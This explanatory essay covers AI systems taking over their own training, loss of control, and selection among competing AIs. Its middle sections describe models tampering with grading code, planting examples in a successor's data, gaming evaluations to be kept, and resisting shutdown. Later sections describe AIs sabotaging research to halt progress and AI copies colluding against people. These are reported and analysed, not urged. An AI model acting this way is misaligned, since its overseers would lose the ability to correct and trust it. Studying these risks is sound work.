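# Whether AI systems could come to control their own training, and what competition among them would favour

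## How a model's training is decided, and where the model can come in

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build the next. The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that sufficiently capable machines could help design more capable successors, but for decades the idea had little to do with how people built AI. Today language models write code for their developers, sort the text that later models learn from, and grade later models' answers. One worry is that the training decisions developers now make could pass step by step to AI systems. Another is that competition would then favour whichever systems are best at gaining resources and successors, whether or not people benefit. Knowing what the training decisions are helps in judging both worries.

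### How developers make a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to guess what comes next in a text. Training automatically adjusts the weights until the model's behaviour scores well on some measure.

Pretraining comes first and uses enormous amounts of text, such as web pages, books and code. For each passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that gave the right token a probability of 0.1 gets a penalty of about 2.3, and one that gave it 0.5 gets about 0.7. An algorithm calculates which way to adjust each weight to lower the penalty, adjusts them all slightly, and moves on to more text. After trillions of tokens, the model can continue almost any document,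 but it has no particular tendency to answer questions.

Developers then fine-tune the model by the same procedure on a much smaller set of examples. Each example pairs a request with a good answer written by a person or an earlier model.

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts at a task instead of copying example answers. It attempts the task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm changes the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader can be a person, a test, or another model. People are slow and expensive, so developers often collect a limited number of human judgements, train a second model to predict them, and use that model as the grader. The present habits of the model being trained shape its attempts, and so affect what it learns next.

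During training, developers save copies of the weights and try variants with different settings. They test these candidates for ability and dangerous behaviour, keep one, and drop the rest. The chosen model often helps produce data for the next model.

### Six decisions

Training requires decisions about the objective, the data, the grader, which version to keep, how to allocate computing power, and when to stop. A model can carry out any of these decisions by working to a specification that people have fixed. It shapes a decision when its work affects the result but people can still overrule it. It makes the decision when its choice stands without effective human review, including when the person who signs off lacks the time or knowledge to disagree.

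| Decision | The model carries it out | The model shapes it | The model decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Turns a written goal into a scoring formula | Drafts goals that people amend | Sets the goal, and training starts on it |
| Data | Runs a filter to people's rules | Judges quality itself; people check samples and can reverse it | Picks the data, and nobody can tell what is missing |
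| Grader | Applies a fixed marking scheme | Writes a scheme that people revise | Sets the standard, and its scores change the weights unaudited |
| Version kept | Runs the tests and tabulates results | Recommends a version | Puts a version into use |
| Computing power | Schedules jobs within a plan | Argues for one experiment over another | Allots the machines |
| When to stop | Halts at a preset score | Advises stopping or going on | Ends or extends the run |

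Models have been most involved in decisions about training data. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) surveys the methods. In one, the builders of a web-text collection called FineWeb-Edu had a language model rate pages for educational value, trained a classifier on the ratings, and used it to filter web pages. Models trained on the filtered text scored 12% higher on a broad knowledge test than models trained on unfiltered text. A crawler called Craw4LLM selects pages earlier in the process, by scoring links before it fetches them. It achieved over 95% of the performance of an ideal selection while fetching 21% of the pages. Both cases are shaping, because people chose what counted as quality, compared the results against a baseline, and could have discarded the filter.

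Grading is harder to classify. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) calls model-made data and models as judges "standard building blocks for frontier models", meaning the most capable ones. When a model grades millions of answers, it decides each score, since nobody reads them all. People may still control the grading standard, provided they audit enough scores to notice when the model departs from it.

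Machines already do much of the work of running experiments. Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, reports an OpenAI employee's statement that the company has largely automated the training of new experimental models, with people directing the experiments. The choice of objective has shifted to machines the least. One specialist told Der Spiegel (2026) that people still decide which part of the code the AI should improve.

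### One training run, and a later one

Suppose a software company has a model, Alder, and wants a successor, Birch, that is better at repairing faulty programs. The engineers ask Alder how to score the repairs. Alder suggests the share of a program's tests that pass after the repair, and the engineers add a penalty for deleting tests. Alder then selects 300,000 of two million old fault reports to train Birch on. The engineers read 200 of the rejects, find that Alder rejected nearly every report in which the customer was wrong about the cause, and put those back. Ordinary tests check whether Birch's repairs work, while Alder scores how clearly Birch explains them, and an engineer checks a sample of Alder's scores.

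The company has set aside three weeks of time on its computers. Alder divides the time among trial runs, and an engineer moves two days from one run to another. Alder recommends a fourth week because the scores are still rising, but the manager says no. Alder then ranks the twelve saved versions that remain, and a committee runs its own tests and picks the one Alder ranked third.

Alder had a hand in all six decisions, and people sometimes overruled it. Suppose that several models later, a descendant of Birch has Alder's old job at the same company. Nobody reads the rejects any more, because the last few samples turned up no problems. The committee has one afternoon to review a 400-page report, the model wrote the tests in it, and the committee has always accepted the top-ranked version. The committee can still formally refuse, but it has no grounds for doing so, and in practice the model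 decides which version the company keeps.

This can happen even if the model is no cleverer than Alder and doesn't want anything. The company could test for it by putting a version with a known defect at the top of the ranking and seeing whether the committee notices.

### Three routes by which decisions could pass to a system

The company in the example took the route of delegation, in which people hand over a task because the model is cheaper or better at it, and later stop checking. Yang and colleagues argue for a learning loop that runs without ongoing human annotation or correction. Expert data is expensive and scarce, they say, and once a model matches its supervisors, their feedback may carry too little information to improve it further. But if people can no longer tell a good answer from a slightly better one, they are also badly placed to review the model that judges the answers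 instead. They might still be able to check the tests, the logs and a few real-world results, and much of the disagreement is about how far those checks can replace reading the answers.

Training can also reward a behaviour that happens to steer later training. If Alder's clarity scores ran slightly high for long explanations, Birch would learn to write long ones. Birch might well favour them when it later became a grader, and so pass the habit on in stronger form. Reinforcement learning can also reinforce only what the model tries. If a model never attempts a certain kind of answer, the grader has nothing to score, and the model keeps avoiding it. Neither effect requires the model to have a plan, or even any information about training.

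Finally, a system could make decisions against its developers' wishes. It might alter the grading code, plant examples in a successor's data, or behave well in tests so that developers keep it rather than another version. This is much more demanding, because the system must have some information about its own training, predict how a given step would change it, and pursue an outcome its developers do not want.

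The routes call for different precautions. Requiring people to approve the final version guards against careless delegation, but it does little about a bias that nobody has noticed, and a system intent on evasion could behave in whatever way would win approval. The routes are also hard to tell apart afterwards, since a skewed data filter looks much the same whether the skew was accidental or deliberate. Delegation creates more opportunities for the other two, because a model with no part in grading or data has few ways to influence training.

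### A scale of five levels

Researchers have tried to put degrees of self-improvement on a scale. The best-known attempt is *The Last AI Built by Humans*, which Duan and colleagues, 35 Chinese researchers in all, released on September 10, 2026. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* connects their interest in the subject to the rising cost of developing advanced models. The levels, as The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) sets them out, run as follows:

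1. The AI carries out upgrades that people designed.
2. It diagnoses its own weak spots and decides how to fix them.
3. It decides what to learn next.
4. It decides how to adapt after deployment, when it is already in use.
5. It can redesign the improvement process itself.

Duan and colleagues placed 491 papers on this scale, with 75.4% at Levels 1 and 2 and 5.9% (about 29 papers) at Level 5. The classification is their own, and because it covers research papers, it doesn't measure how developers build the models they sell.

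A high level on the scale does not establish that anything got better. According to *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026), Duan and colleagues themselves separate structural from effective recursion, roughly the difference between having a loop and having a loop that works. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a project on reusable skills for robots, uses the scale carefully. It places its own loop at the first three levels and calls a gain self-improvement only where a comparison line shows what the gain is relative to.

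Level 5 also does not mean that people have lost control, because the scale ranks how much of the improvement process a system runs, not whether anyone can overrule it. As The Rundown AI notes, the roadmap still allows people to set objectives, protect the evaluations, grant resources and veto releases at that level. In terms of the six decisions, a Level 5 system could rebuild the whole method of training while people kept the objective, the final tests, the computing power and the choice of version. Conversely, the company's later model only filtered data, wrote tests and ranked versions, but it ended up deciding which successor the company kept.

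### Telling routine development from recursion

If nearly every developer uses models to build models, the term "recursive self-improvement" could cover all AI development. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, has started a programme on the problem. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krystal Jackson, its director for AI security research, asks how to distinguish recursive self-improvement from routine AI development, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. The second question concerns how a developer has arranged the work more than how capable a given model is. The Institute's page on its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* reports broad agreement that recursively self-improving systems need a new kind of oversight, but no consensus on what form it should take.

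*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) offers a usable test, which is whether a change that the system keeps alters how the next improvement comes about. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) makes a similar distinction. A system that revises an answer without keeping the revision has made a local improvement. A system that stores the lesson and uses it later shows persistent adaptation. Development becomes recursive when the system modifies the procedures that generate, evaluate or accept future updates.

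By this test, a Birch that is only better at repairing programs is a routine product, but the company has crossed the line if Birch rewrites the filter that will choose its successor's data. A model that is better at repairing programs is probably also better at writing data filters, so almost any general gain carries over into the next round, and the answer is more often a matter of degree than a clear yes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that the process can involve people, AI agents, automated tests and computers together, and need not be one AI rewriting itself. Any claim about it therefore has to specify how much people are involved, and where.

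### Selection, and the three places it acts

The argument about competition can apply before AI systems recursively improve themselves. According to *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, many present systems already involve selection and inheritance without changing their own update procedures.

Selection is the process by which variants that do better at being kept, copied or funded become more common. It needs variation (the candidates differ), inheritance (successors resemble what they came from) and unequal success (some candidates leave more successors because of how they differ). The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks bases an argument about AI and competition on these conditions. A small advantage is enough for one variant to become dominant. If two variants start out equally common and one multiplies by 1.1 each round while the other only replaces itself, the first makes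 up 99% of the total after 50 rounds. A system's fitness is how much it gets copied, kept or given resources to produce successors, which need not match its usefulness to people.

Within a training run, the variants are the different ways a model attempts a task. The grader's scores determine how well each one succeeds, and the weights carry the favoured tendencies forward. The comparison with biology is loose here, because an algorithm is adjusting one set of numbers and no population is breeding. Still, the tendencies that spread are those the grader scores highly, including ones its designers never meant to reward.

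Choosing between candidate versions of a model resembles breeding. Developers compare saved copies and build the next model from the winner's weights, data or methods. Some research systems automate this step. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, is a program that modifies its own code, tests each modified version and keeps a varied archive of versions from which later ones can be built. Whoever runs the tests and picks the winner decides what counts as success, so a model given that job would also control what later versions are selected for.

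Customers and investors choose between products. When a model sells well, its developer earns money for computing power and reuses the model's data and methods in the next one, and rivals imitate it. A developer can withdraw its own product, but it cannot stop customers from moving to a competitor's, and no single person or company decides what makes a product succeed.

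## The argument that control over training could pass to the systems themselves

### Butler, Good and Omohundro

The idea that people could lose control over how machines develop dates back to at least June 1863, when the English writer Samuel Butler argued in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a New Zealand newspaper, that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". Machines already helped to make other machines, he wrote, though they still depended on people to build, feed and repair them. Every day more people spent their working lives tending and improving machines, and they supplied each missing ability because it was in their interest, so his argument does not require machines to plot against anyone. Butler called for the destruction of every machine, and added that if this was impossible, the harm had already happened.

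I. J. Good proposed a much faster mechanism for this process in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that would far surpass people at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, and said an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine before the end of the twentieth century. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge quotes the passage in his essay *Technological Singularity*, including a condition that shorter quotations leave out. The machine would be the last invention people would need to make only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

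Neither Butler nor Good explained why a machine would pursue its own improvement. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, offered a reason that applies to almost any goal. For example, a robot whose only goal is to play chess well has reason to improve itself, because a faster algorithm would help it in every later game. It also has reason to resist being switched off, which would end its games, and to acquire more computing power, which would help it play. It has reason to protect its goal too, because a future version that preferred draughts would play less chess. Omohundro thought that barriers against self-modification would fail, since a capable system would treat them as problems to solve.

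All this assumes that the system behaves as if it had consistent goals. Omohundro defends this assumption by arguing that inconsistency is wasteful. A system that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will burn fuel driving in circles, and rivals can exploit it. Competition should remove such preferences, or the system may find and remove them itself. This argument is about where very powerful systems end up, and it does not establish that a language model trained today has consistent goals.

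Omohundro also argued that a self-improving system would have to be very careful about any change, because if it changed its goals by accident, it would behave badly by its present standards for the rest of its existence. In *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the website for their 2025 book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, though not necessarily in ways people would like.

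### Five premises, and what would refute them

The present-day argument starts from how developers work, and it can do without a machine that wants anything:

1. AI systems become better than people at the work of training, or nearly as good and much cheaper.
2. Delegating the work pays, so developers delegate it.
3. Human review weakens as the work gets faster and harder to follow.
4. Each system then shapes its successor more than people do.
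5. Taking the decisions back becomes costly.

If all five hold, AI systems end up deciding how to train their successors, and people cannot easily reverse this. All are empirical claims, although the fourth depends on how one measures influence.

Models might never get good enough at the work. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) attributes much of their recent progress to training on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics and coding. Salvaggio doubts that the gains extend to the rest of research. The paper cites an experiment that gave AI agents the research questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and had human researchers grade the results. The agents could do the engineering, but they stuck with approaches that had plainly failed. If that weakness lasted, people would keep choosing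 the direction of research. They might still lose control of other decisions, since filtering data and grading answers don't require skill at picking research questions.

Delegation might also be uneconomical. Checking and repairing a model's work could cost more than the model saves, or a law could make unreviewed training expensive. If developers tried delegation and then went back to doing the work themselves, that would be strong evidence against the argument. But competition encourages delegation, because a developer that reviews everything may fall behind one that doesn't.

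Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, compares the people who approve an AI system's proposed steps to a judge deciding on bail who learns only that an opaque program has labelled the defendant "high-risk". Conitzer thinks that if experienced judges defer to such a simple program in a familiar setting, people will find it even harder to resist a superhuman system arguing about a more capable one. The comparison is suggestive, but courts differ from AI labs, and a developer could measure the effect directly by planting defects in the work under review and repeating the test as the work speeds up. If reviewers keep finding the same share of the defects, the premise that review will weaken is false.

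Reviewers could use AI to keep up. Some researchers hope to automate alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Conitzer welcomes the help but objects to full automation, because building the automated researcher would then be the last alignment work people do. They would have to get it right without a clear idea of the dangers ahead. Partial automation avoids this problem as long as people can test the reviewing model on cases where they know the answer.

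Even weak review may keep people's influence dominant if reviewers compare each model with the original specification. Suppose each system adds one unit of unwanted drift to its successor, and reviewers remove half of all the drift since that specification. The remaining drift never exceeds one unit. If they remove only a tenth, it levels off at nine units. In general, reviewers who remove a share *c* leave at most (1 − *c*)/*c* units. But if they compare each model only with its immediate predecessor, they see only the newest drift. Removing half of that leaves half a unit per round, which adds up to ten units after twenty rounds and keeps growing. These calculations assume that the drift added per round stays constant.

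A developer could test whose influence is greater by training four successors, one for each combination of two human specifications and two helper models. If changing the specification makes more difference than changing the helper, people still have the larger influence, provided the specifications don't differ far more than the helpers do. It is easier to measure how much the developer would lose by taking decisions back from the model. The developer could run one training cycle in which people and simple programs do the model's usual work, and compare the time, money and quality with those of a normal cycle. A small gap that didn't grow from year to year would refute the last premise.

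The argument needs all five premises, so doubts about them add up. If each had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance of all five being true would be about 33%. But they are not independent, because more capable models make delegation more attractive, review harder and human work slower by comparison. Anyone who becomes more confident of the first premise should therefore become more confident of the others too.

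### Passive and active loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its classification on the distinction between costly and impossible. A developer that could retrain from an old model, but only at ruinous expense, would be in the costly category. Regaining control might be impossible if copies of the system were running on machines nobody could find.

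*Signals in the Noise* (2026) uses a looser definition, in which loss of control is a matter of degree and even a chatbot getting round a guardrail technically counts. It describes how loss of control can accumulate through drift, dependency and the displacement of people from decisions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* also predicts that it will emerge gradually. The gradual view fits training decisions better, since a company can lose control of the data while still controlling the budget.

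*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers the possibilities that people passively cede control, that systems actively undermine it, and that people deliberately release a highly autonomous system. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes the passive and active kinds in more detail. In passive loss, people delegate important decisions because they trust the systems or face competitive pressure, and the decisions then become too complex or opaque to oversee. In active loss, a system evades or opposes oversight. The committee that always accepted the top-ranked version was moving towards passive loss. A model that altered its own grading code to avoid correction would be an example of active loss.

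| Premise | Passive loss | Active loss |
|---|---|---|
| Systems become better at the work | Cheap and good enough will do | The system must be able to predict and evade correction |
| Delegating pays | Essential | The system needs only enough access to affect its training |
| Review weakens | Essential | The system must find a gap in review or make one |
| Each system shapes its successor more than people do | Essential | Unnecessary, since one system can resist correction by itself |
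| Taking decisions back is costly | People lose skills and come to depend on the system | The system resists |

The argument for active loss also needs a premise missing from the list, that systems tend to use their abilities against human control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this a harmful propensity and lists it with capability and opportunity as one of three conditions that must all be met.

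The evidence people usually cite concerns the active version. Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies of eight properties, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". They used the phrase to describe the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. No study showed convincingly that its findings would apply in real use, and the systems studied dated from mid-2025 or earlier. The assessment did not cover passive loss, so doubts about the deception experiments are not yet a reason to dismiss the passive argument, which depends more on how committees and engineers behave than on what a model is inclined to do.

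### Can people take the work back?

A developer can usually reverse a decision to delegate. It keeps copies of earlier models, it controls the computers, and it can pay people to read the rejected data again. Under the Safety Report's definition, people have not lost control if they can easily regain it.

Like the committee's formal right to refuse, though, this option is of little use unless someone notices a problem, and the review meant to catch problems has weakened. The company also needs staff who can still do the work, and it must accept slower progress. Butler's remark about the impossibility of destroying the machines is an extreme version of the same point.

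Going back alone may also leave a developer worse off. Conitzer models two parties, each choosing whether to start recursive self-improvement. A party that starts gains 1, and each start does expected damage of *r* to both parties. If the damages add up, starting changes a party's own result by 1 − *r* whatever the other does, so each starts when *r* is below 1. If both start, each ends up with 1 − 2*r*, which is worse than the 0 each would get if neither started when *r* is above 1/2. When *r* is between 1/2 and 1, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each has reason to start but both would prefer that neither did.

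Conitzer then supposes that a second start adds no further damage, perhaps because one disaster would ruin everything. If *r* is 1.5, both parties get 0 if neither starts and −0.5 if both do, but a party that holds back alone gets −1.5. So if each expects the other to start, both start. Conitzer compares them to neighbours in a possibly very flammable house, each lighting candles because the other will anyway. They could have reached this point gradually, lighting tiny candles for years until one day the shops had only large ones. Neither neighbour would light a candle if the other could be trusted not to, so an agreement would need much less policing than in a prisoner's dilemma.

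The objection defeats any claim that delegation must end in loss of control, but its strength depends on what the developer has kept. A company that preserves its older models and regularly practises working without the new ones has a good answer to the argument, but the right to intervene is not enough on its own.

### Do people still decide if they set the objective and the budget?

In *The Myth of Recursive AI Self-Improvement*, Pickering (2026) accepts that models help to build other models, but calls this AI-assisted development because people still choose the objectives and curate and check the data from outside. On this view, developers remain in charge however much of the work they hand over to models.

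Setting an objective is only part of being in control, however. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argue that it has four requirements. People must be able to set goals and change them later. They need a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and acting on it. They need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way ("requisite variety"). The goals of the parts must also fit the goal of the whole.

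All of these can fail even while people set the objective and control the budget. Suppose the managers of the company that built Birch ask for a successor that repairs programs reliably and explains the repairs clearly. If the model writes all the progress reports, the managers have no independent way to check how training is going. They influence the run mainly by supplying or withholding money, but it involves thousands of choices about data and scores. The grader may reward long explanations when the managers wanted clear ones. If changing the objective would mean discarding two years of work, the managers may be unable to change it in practice.

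An objective also needs interpretation. Uuk and colleagues draw on the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who distinguishes several kinds of control. A system can follow orders literally, apply common sense to them, work out what people intend, or act without orders by doing what it believes people would approve of. Literal obedience is unsafe because people rarely state everything they mean. But each step away from literal obedience leaves the system to decide more of what the objective is.

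Whoever controls the money can still stop a training run by refusing to pay for its computing power. But this safeguard works only against dangers that somebody has noticed and considers serious enough to justify the loss from stopping.

### Does it matter that there is no single "self"?

Salvaggio asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is, since a new model has different weights from the one that helped make it. Drawing on a technical paper, Salvaggio answers that each improvement loop replaces human judgement on a particular task with an automatic signal. Talk of a system improving "itself" hides the question of whether that signal is any good. Salvaggio also compares a closed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. Copies of one model tend to converge on the same ideas, and without varied input the loop may produce noise instead of progress.

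The forum post *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* separates an "easy" form, in which AIs replace human researchers and develop better AIs, from a "hard" form, in which a system rewrites itself while keeping its memories and goals. The five premises involve only the easy form, so no single system has to persist. This makes little difference to the passive version of the argument, because a committee that approves every recommendation has given up the decision whether the recommendations come from Alder, a descendant of Alder, or three unrelated models. Chin and colleagues add that people can lose control without any AI system gaining it.

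The objection is stronger against the active version. A single system can resist correction without any successor, but a plan that spans several generations requires later systems to share the aims of earlier ones, and ordinary training does not guarantee that.

Salvaggio's point about noise is relevant to how far improvement can go, and therefore to Good's intelligence explosion. It is less reassuring about control. People would probably step in if the loop visibly deteriorated, and that would restore their part in it. But if it deteriorated in ways that its own tests didn't detect, they would have a worse model without knowing why.

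### Might a capable system refuse to build its successor?

Omohundro's warning about accidental changes of goal leads to another objection. A system able to build a more capable successor might decline to, for much the same reasons that people worry about building one. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) argues this using the example of a system trained to make paper clips. Training rewarded the system for bending metal into the right shape, so it may have come to value bending rather than paper clips. (Salib, a law professor, treats talk of a system's values as a metaphor for how it acts.) The system then trains a successor with the same scoring formula. The successor finds that casting is more efficient and comes to value casting. It scores higher on the formula, but by the first system's standards it wastes metal, and it would be the stronger of the two if they competed for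 resources.

Copying the formula therefore does not copy the goal, because of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns to pursue something that merely went along with reward in training. Salib cites an experiment in which a system learned to open chests with keys, where chests always outnumbered keys. When the researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before it opened the last chest. The system would not avoid the problem by modifying itself instead of building something separate. Salib, posting on the AI Alignment Forum as petersalib, answers that a modified system whose goals had shifted would want to keep its new goals and would not change back.

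Salib argues that whether a system refuses to improve itself depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk of doing so, and aligning the improved version with its present goals. Salib thinks that recognising the risk is the easiest, since most people can follow the argument, and that alignment is the hardest. A system would then understand the danger before it could build a successor, and would hold off until it had solved alignment. Salib predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". Of the six possible orders, three of the more dangerous-looking ones put alignment before self-improvement. Salib replies that these are likely only if alignment is fairly easy, in which case people would probably solve it too.

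The argument applies only to systems that have goals and some awareness of them. Salib acknowledges in a footnote that people might use narrow systems without such awareness to improve AI, and calls this a serious danger, but leaves it outside the argument. Passive loss of control can happen with such tools. A model that filters data doesn't need the goal of creating a successor, because the developer has already decided to build one. Developers can also retrain or replace a model that refuses, and a system that doesn't care whether its goals survive has no reason to refuse. Some improvements also carry less risk for the system. Salib concedes this for faster hardware, although even a much faster copy might develop different priorities.

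A little evidence bears on whether AI systems would refuse to train successors. Conitzer asked a publicly available AI system to train the largest language model it could. It did so from a single prompt, then tried various improvements when asked. The new model was tiny and no threat to the system that made it, so Salib's argument gives no reason to expect a refusal. Salvaggio reports a more informative estimate from the independent evaluator METR, which attributed about 80% of a recent speed-up at the AI developer Anthropic to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. Models there are helping to build successors more capable than themselves, which is hard to reconcile with a plateau unless present models lack the kind of goals Salib has in mind. Experiments that let models choose how to train a successor test Salib's argument more directly.

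Refusal would offer little reassurance about control. Salib suggests that capable systems might cooperate to hold back AI progress, perhaps by reading each other's code, and might also stop people from continuing it by corrupting research data, adding bugs to code or damaging hardware. This could prevent Good's intelligence explosion, but it would also be an active loss of control, because AI systems would have decided when training should stop and enforced that decision against their developers' wishes.

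## The argument from selection among competing systems, and the comparison with domestication

If AI systems improve faster when they direct more of their own training, competition would favour those systems and the companies that let them do so. Suppose one developer lets its model choose data, grade answers and pick the next version, and improves its products faster than a rival that keeps people in those jobs. Customers and investors move to the faster developer, and the rival has to copy the arrangement or shrink. This would happen even if everyone involved would have preferred a slower pace.

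In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) give a mathematical argument for the first half of this. They compare three ways a population can adjust after its environment changes. In Darwinian evolution, individuals keep the behaviour they inherit, and the population improves only because the better-suited ones multiply. In Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn and pass on what they learned. In agent-directed evolution, individuals also decide how many variants of themselves to generate, test them, and keep the best. If learning works well enough, populations adapt fastest in the long run under agent-directed evolution and slowest under Darwinian evolution.

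The advantage of trying more variants depends on the test used to select among them. If the test measures the wrong thing, trying more variants leads the population to the wrong behaviour sooner, even as its test scores keep rising. Selection by real results can eventually correct the error, but perhaps slowly. A developer that hands over its training to an AI system might therefore pull ahead with a model that improves only on its own tests, until customers notice.

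### Three meanings of "most effective"

The claim that competition favours the most effective systems can mean at least three things. Birch, the program-repairing model from the earlier example, is effective for customers if its repairs work. It is effective at scoring if it gets high marks from graders and on tests. It is effective at spreading if people run many copies of it, train later models on its output and give it more computing power. Only effectiveness at spreading is fitness in the evolutionary sense.

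A model that repairs programs well tends to score well and sell well, but usefulness, scores and sales don't always go together. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, describes a system that learned to play a boat-racing game in which hitting targets earned points. It circled, hitting the same three targets, crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the course, yet it outscored systems that raced properly. Hendrycks also imagines two AIs, one easy to switch off and the other so entangled in a company's daily operations that removing it would be a nuisance. The company is more likely to keep the second, even if the first does better work. A useful model may also hardly spread if it costs too much to run.

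Much of the disagreement about selection comes from switching between these meanings. Economists have good reasons to expect markets to reward products that customers find useful, but the worrying conclusion is about which systems spread, and it needs a separate argument.

### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, claims that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. "Selfish" here means tending to spread oneself or one's traits at others' expense, which requires no feelings or intentions. For example, the lancet liver fluke, a parasite, makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat it and become the fluke's next host. Flukes that had this effect on ants left more descendants, so the trait spread without any fluke planning it.

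Hendrycks first argues that AI meets the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection (variation, inheritance and unequal success). Companies, armies and private users want systems for different purposes, so the systems will vary, and people will copy the more accurate and efficient ones more often. Traits can pass even between competitors. Microsoft's Edge browser, for example, now runs on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome.

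Competition then determines which traits succeed. In Hendrycks's scenario, one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it does better whenever it can gain by breaking the law undetected. Managers who have found no errors for months stop checking, and they give the agents vaguer goals, bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies and countries that hold back fall behind those that don't. Hendrycks thinks developers have already traded safety for performance in this way. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that people could read. The learning systems that replaced such programs are more capable, but their developers have trouble explaining or predicting what they do. That history is good evidence that competition can lead developers to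 accept systems they understand less well, but it isn't evidence that the newer systems are more selfish.

Evolution also depends more on the number of generations than on elapsed time. Hendrycks suggests that millions or billions of AI generations could pass within a human lifetime. That pace is more plausible if a generation is a change to an agent's instructions or code, which takes seconds, than if it is a new frontier model, which takes weeks or months to train.

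Natural selection has also produced a great deal of helpfulness, so Hendrycks has to explain why it wouldn't make AIs helpful to people. He goes through the known mechanisms behind helpfulness one at a time.

Animals may help others who can return the favour or who will spread word of their generosity. Such reciprocity would give an AI reason to help people only while people had something to offer it. People cooperate with one another but seldom with ravens, and an AI far more capable than people might gain as little from them as they gain from ravens.

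Animals also help their relatives. Under a rule named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, a trait for helping spreads when *rb* > *c*, where *b* is the benefit to the one helped, *c* is the cost to the helper, and *r* is how closely related they are. (Hendrycks states the inequality the wrong way round, but the conclusion follows from the correct version.) If *r* is close to zero, as it is between people and AIs, almost no benefit is large enough for the trait to spread. Between two copies of one model, *r* is close to 1, so selection would favour any help for which *b* is greater than *c*. Kinship would therefore tend to make AIs help each other at people's expense. Selection between groups has a similar result if all-AI groups outperform groups that include both AIs and people.

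Finally, AIs might reason their way to morality. Hendrycks replies that this would protect people only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for people, and AIs act on them. Any of these conditions could fail. For example, an AI that concluded it should maximise total pleasure might decide that people use too much space and energy.

In the last step of the argument, selfishness in AI systems and the loss of human control would reinforce each other. Selfish systems would weaken human control, perhaps by persuading their overseers to delegate more, by arguing that an off-switch makes them unreliable, or by becoming part of power grids and financial systems. People would then have less say over which systems get copied, so selection would more strongly favour systems that spread, and the next systems would be more selfish still. Once AIs ran the projects that develop new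 AIs, those least constrained by their original programmers would change fastest and drift furthest.

Hendrycks doesn't regard this as inevitable. Better training objectives, constraints inside the systems, and institutions could each help, and worldwide coordination could reduce the competition. The loop would also have to start while people still choose which systems to copy, and they might replace a system because it had made itself hard to switch off.

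The reasoning about kinship has a related gap, because Hamilton's rule is about animals whose own behaviour determines how many offspring they and their relatives leave, whereas people do most of the copying of AI systems. Like AI systems, dogs are not closely related to people, but living with people has greatly helped gentle dogs reproduce.

### The reply from domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept Lewontin's conditions as a minimal definition of natural selection and grant that AI development can satisfy them. But dog breeding satisfies them too, so we can infer little from them about which traits selection will favour.

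They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of a "Darwinian space" to show how much the minimal definition leaves out. Godfrey-Smith places evolving populations on several scales, such as how faithfully traits pass from parent to offspring, whether small changes have small effects on success, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Typical wild populations are near the Darwinian end of these scales. Empires are a marginal case because they grow and decline but have no clear moment of reproduction. Most computer viruses are also marginal because they copy themselves without mutating.

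Boudry and Friederich consider AI development far from a typical case of natural selection. Biological variation mostly consists of small, undirected changes, whereas engineers can redesign a large part of a system at once, with some idea of what the change will do. Traits also cross between AI lineages because companies borrow from their competitors. Lines of descent therefore mix, which they argue weakens natural selection.

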